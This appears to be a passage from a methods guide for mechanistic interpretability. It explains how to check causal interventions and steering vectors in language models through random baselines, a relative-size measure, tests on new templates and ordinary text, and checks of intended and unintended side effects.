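The basic check is to repeat the intervention on random sets of the same size, chosen from the same kinds of component and preferably the same layers. The random sets should also get equally good edits, as the experiment with truthful heads showed. A direction should be compared with both random and meaningful directions of the same length. In Qwen, the steering vector would have looked fairly specific compared with a random direction, but comparing it with the vector for another task showed that it wasn't. A direction found by a search also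 needs a control task with arbitrary words, like the one in CausalGym.

To check for unnatural values, researchers can compare the size of the intervention with the difference between two real prompts:

relative size = ‖change made‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

A full patch of a component has a relative size of 1. An intervention that works at a relative size of 50 but not at 1 probably doesn't reproduce what the model normally does at that point. An intervention with a relative size near 1 can still create an unnatural combination of activations, so a patch of one direction inside an MLP layer also needs to be compared with a patch of the whole layer. If only the single-direction patch has an effect, it may work through a normally inactive route or by changing one signal without the others that usually cancel it.

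Testing on new sentence templates shows whether a result depends on the wording used to find it. This test misses some problems, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 still had its effect on new templates. Ordinary text is a harder test because it contains constructions the experimenter didn't think of. The pythia-1b circuit worked on Wikipedia sentences and with new nouns and verbs, but adding one adverb before the verb halved its sufficiency. For facts, the equivalent test is rewording the question, as Niu and colleagues did with synonyms.

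Researchers should also test other behaviours, including some that the intervention should change and some that it should not. If an intervention makes the model treat a plural subject as singular, the model should also prefer "itself" to "themselves" later in the sentence and use a singular form for a second verb with the same subject. An intervention that only makes "is" more likely would have neither effect. The verbs of other subjects and the model's predictions on unrelated text should stay the same. After a weight edit meant to remove a fact, researchers can also ask about the fact in another format, or briefly retrain the model on related facts, to see whether the old answer returns.
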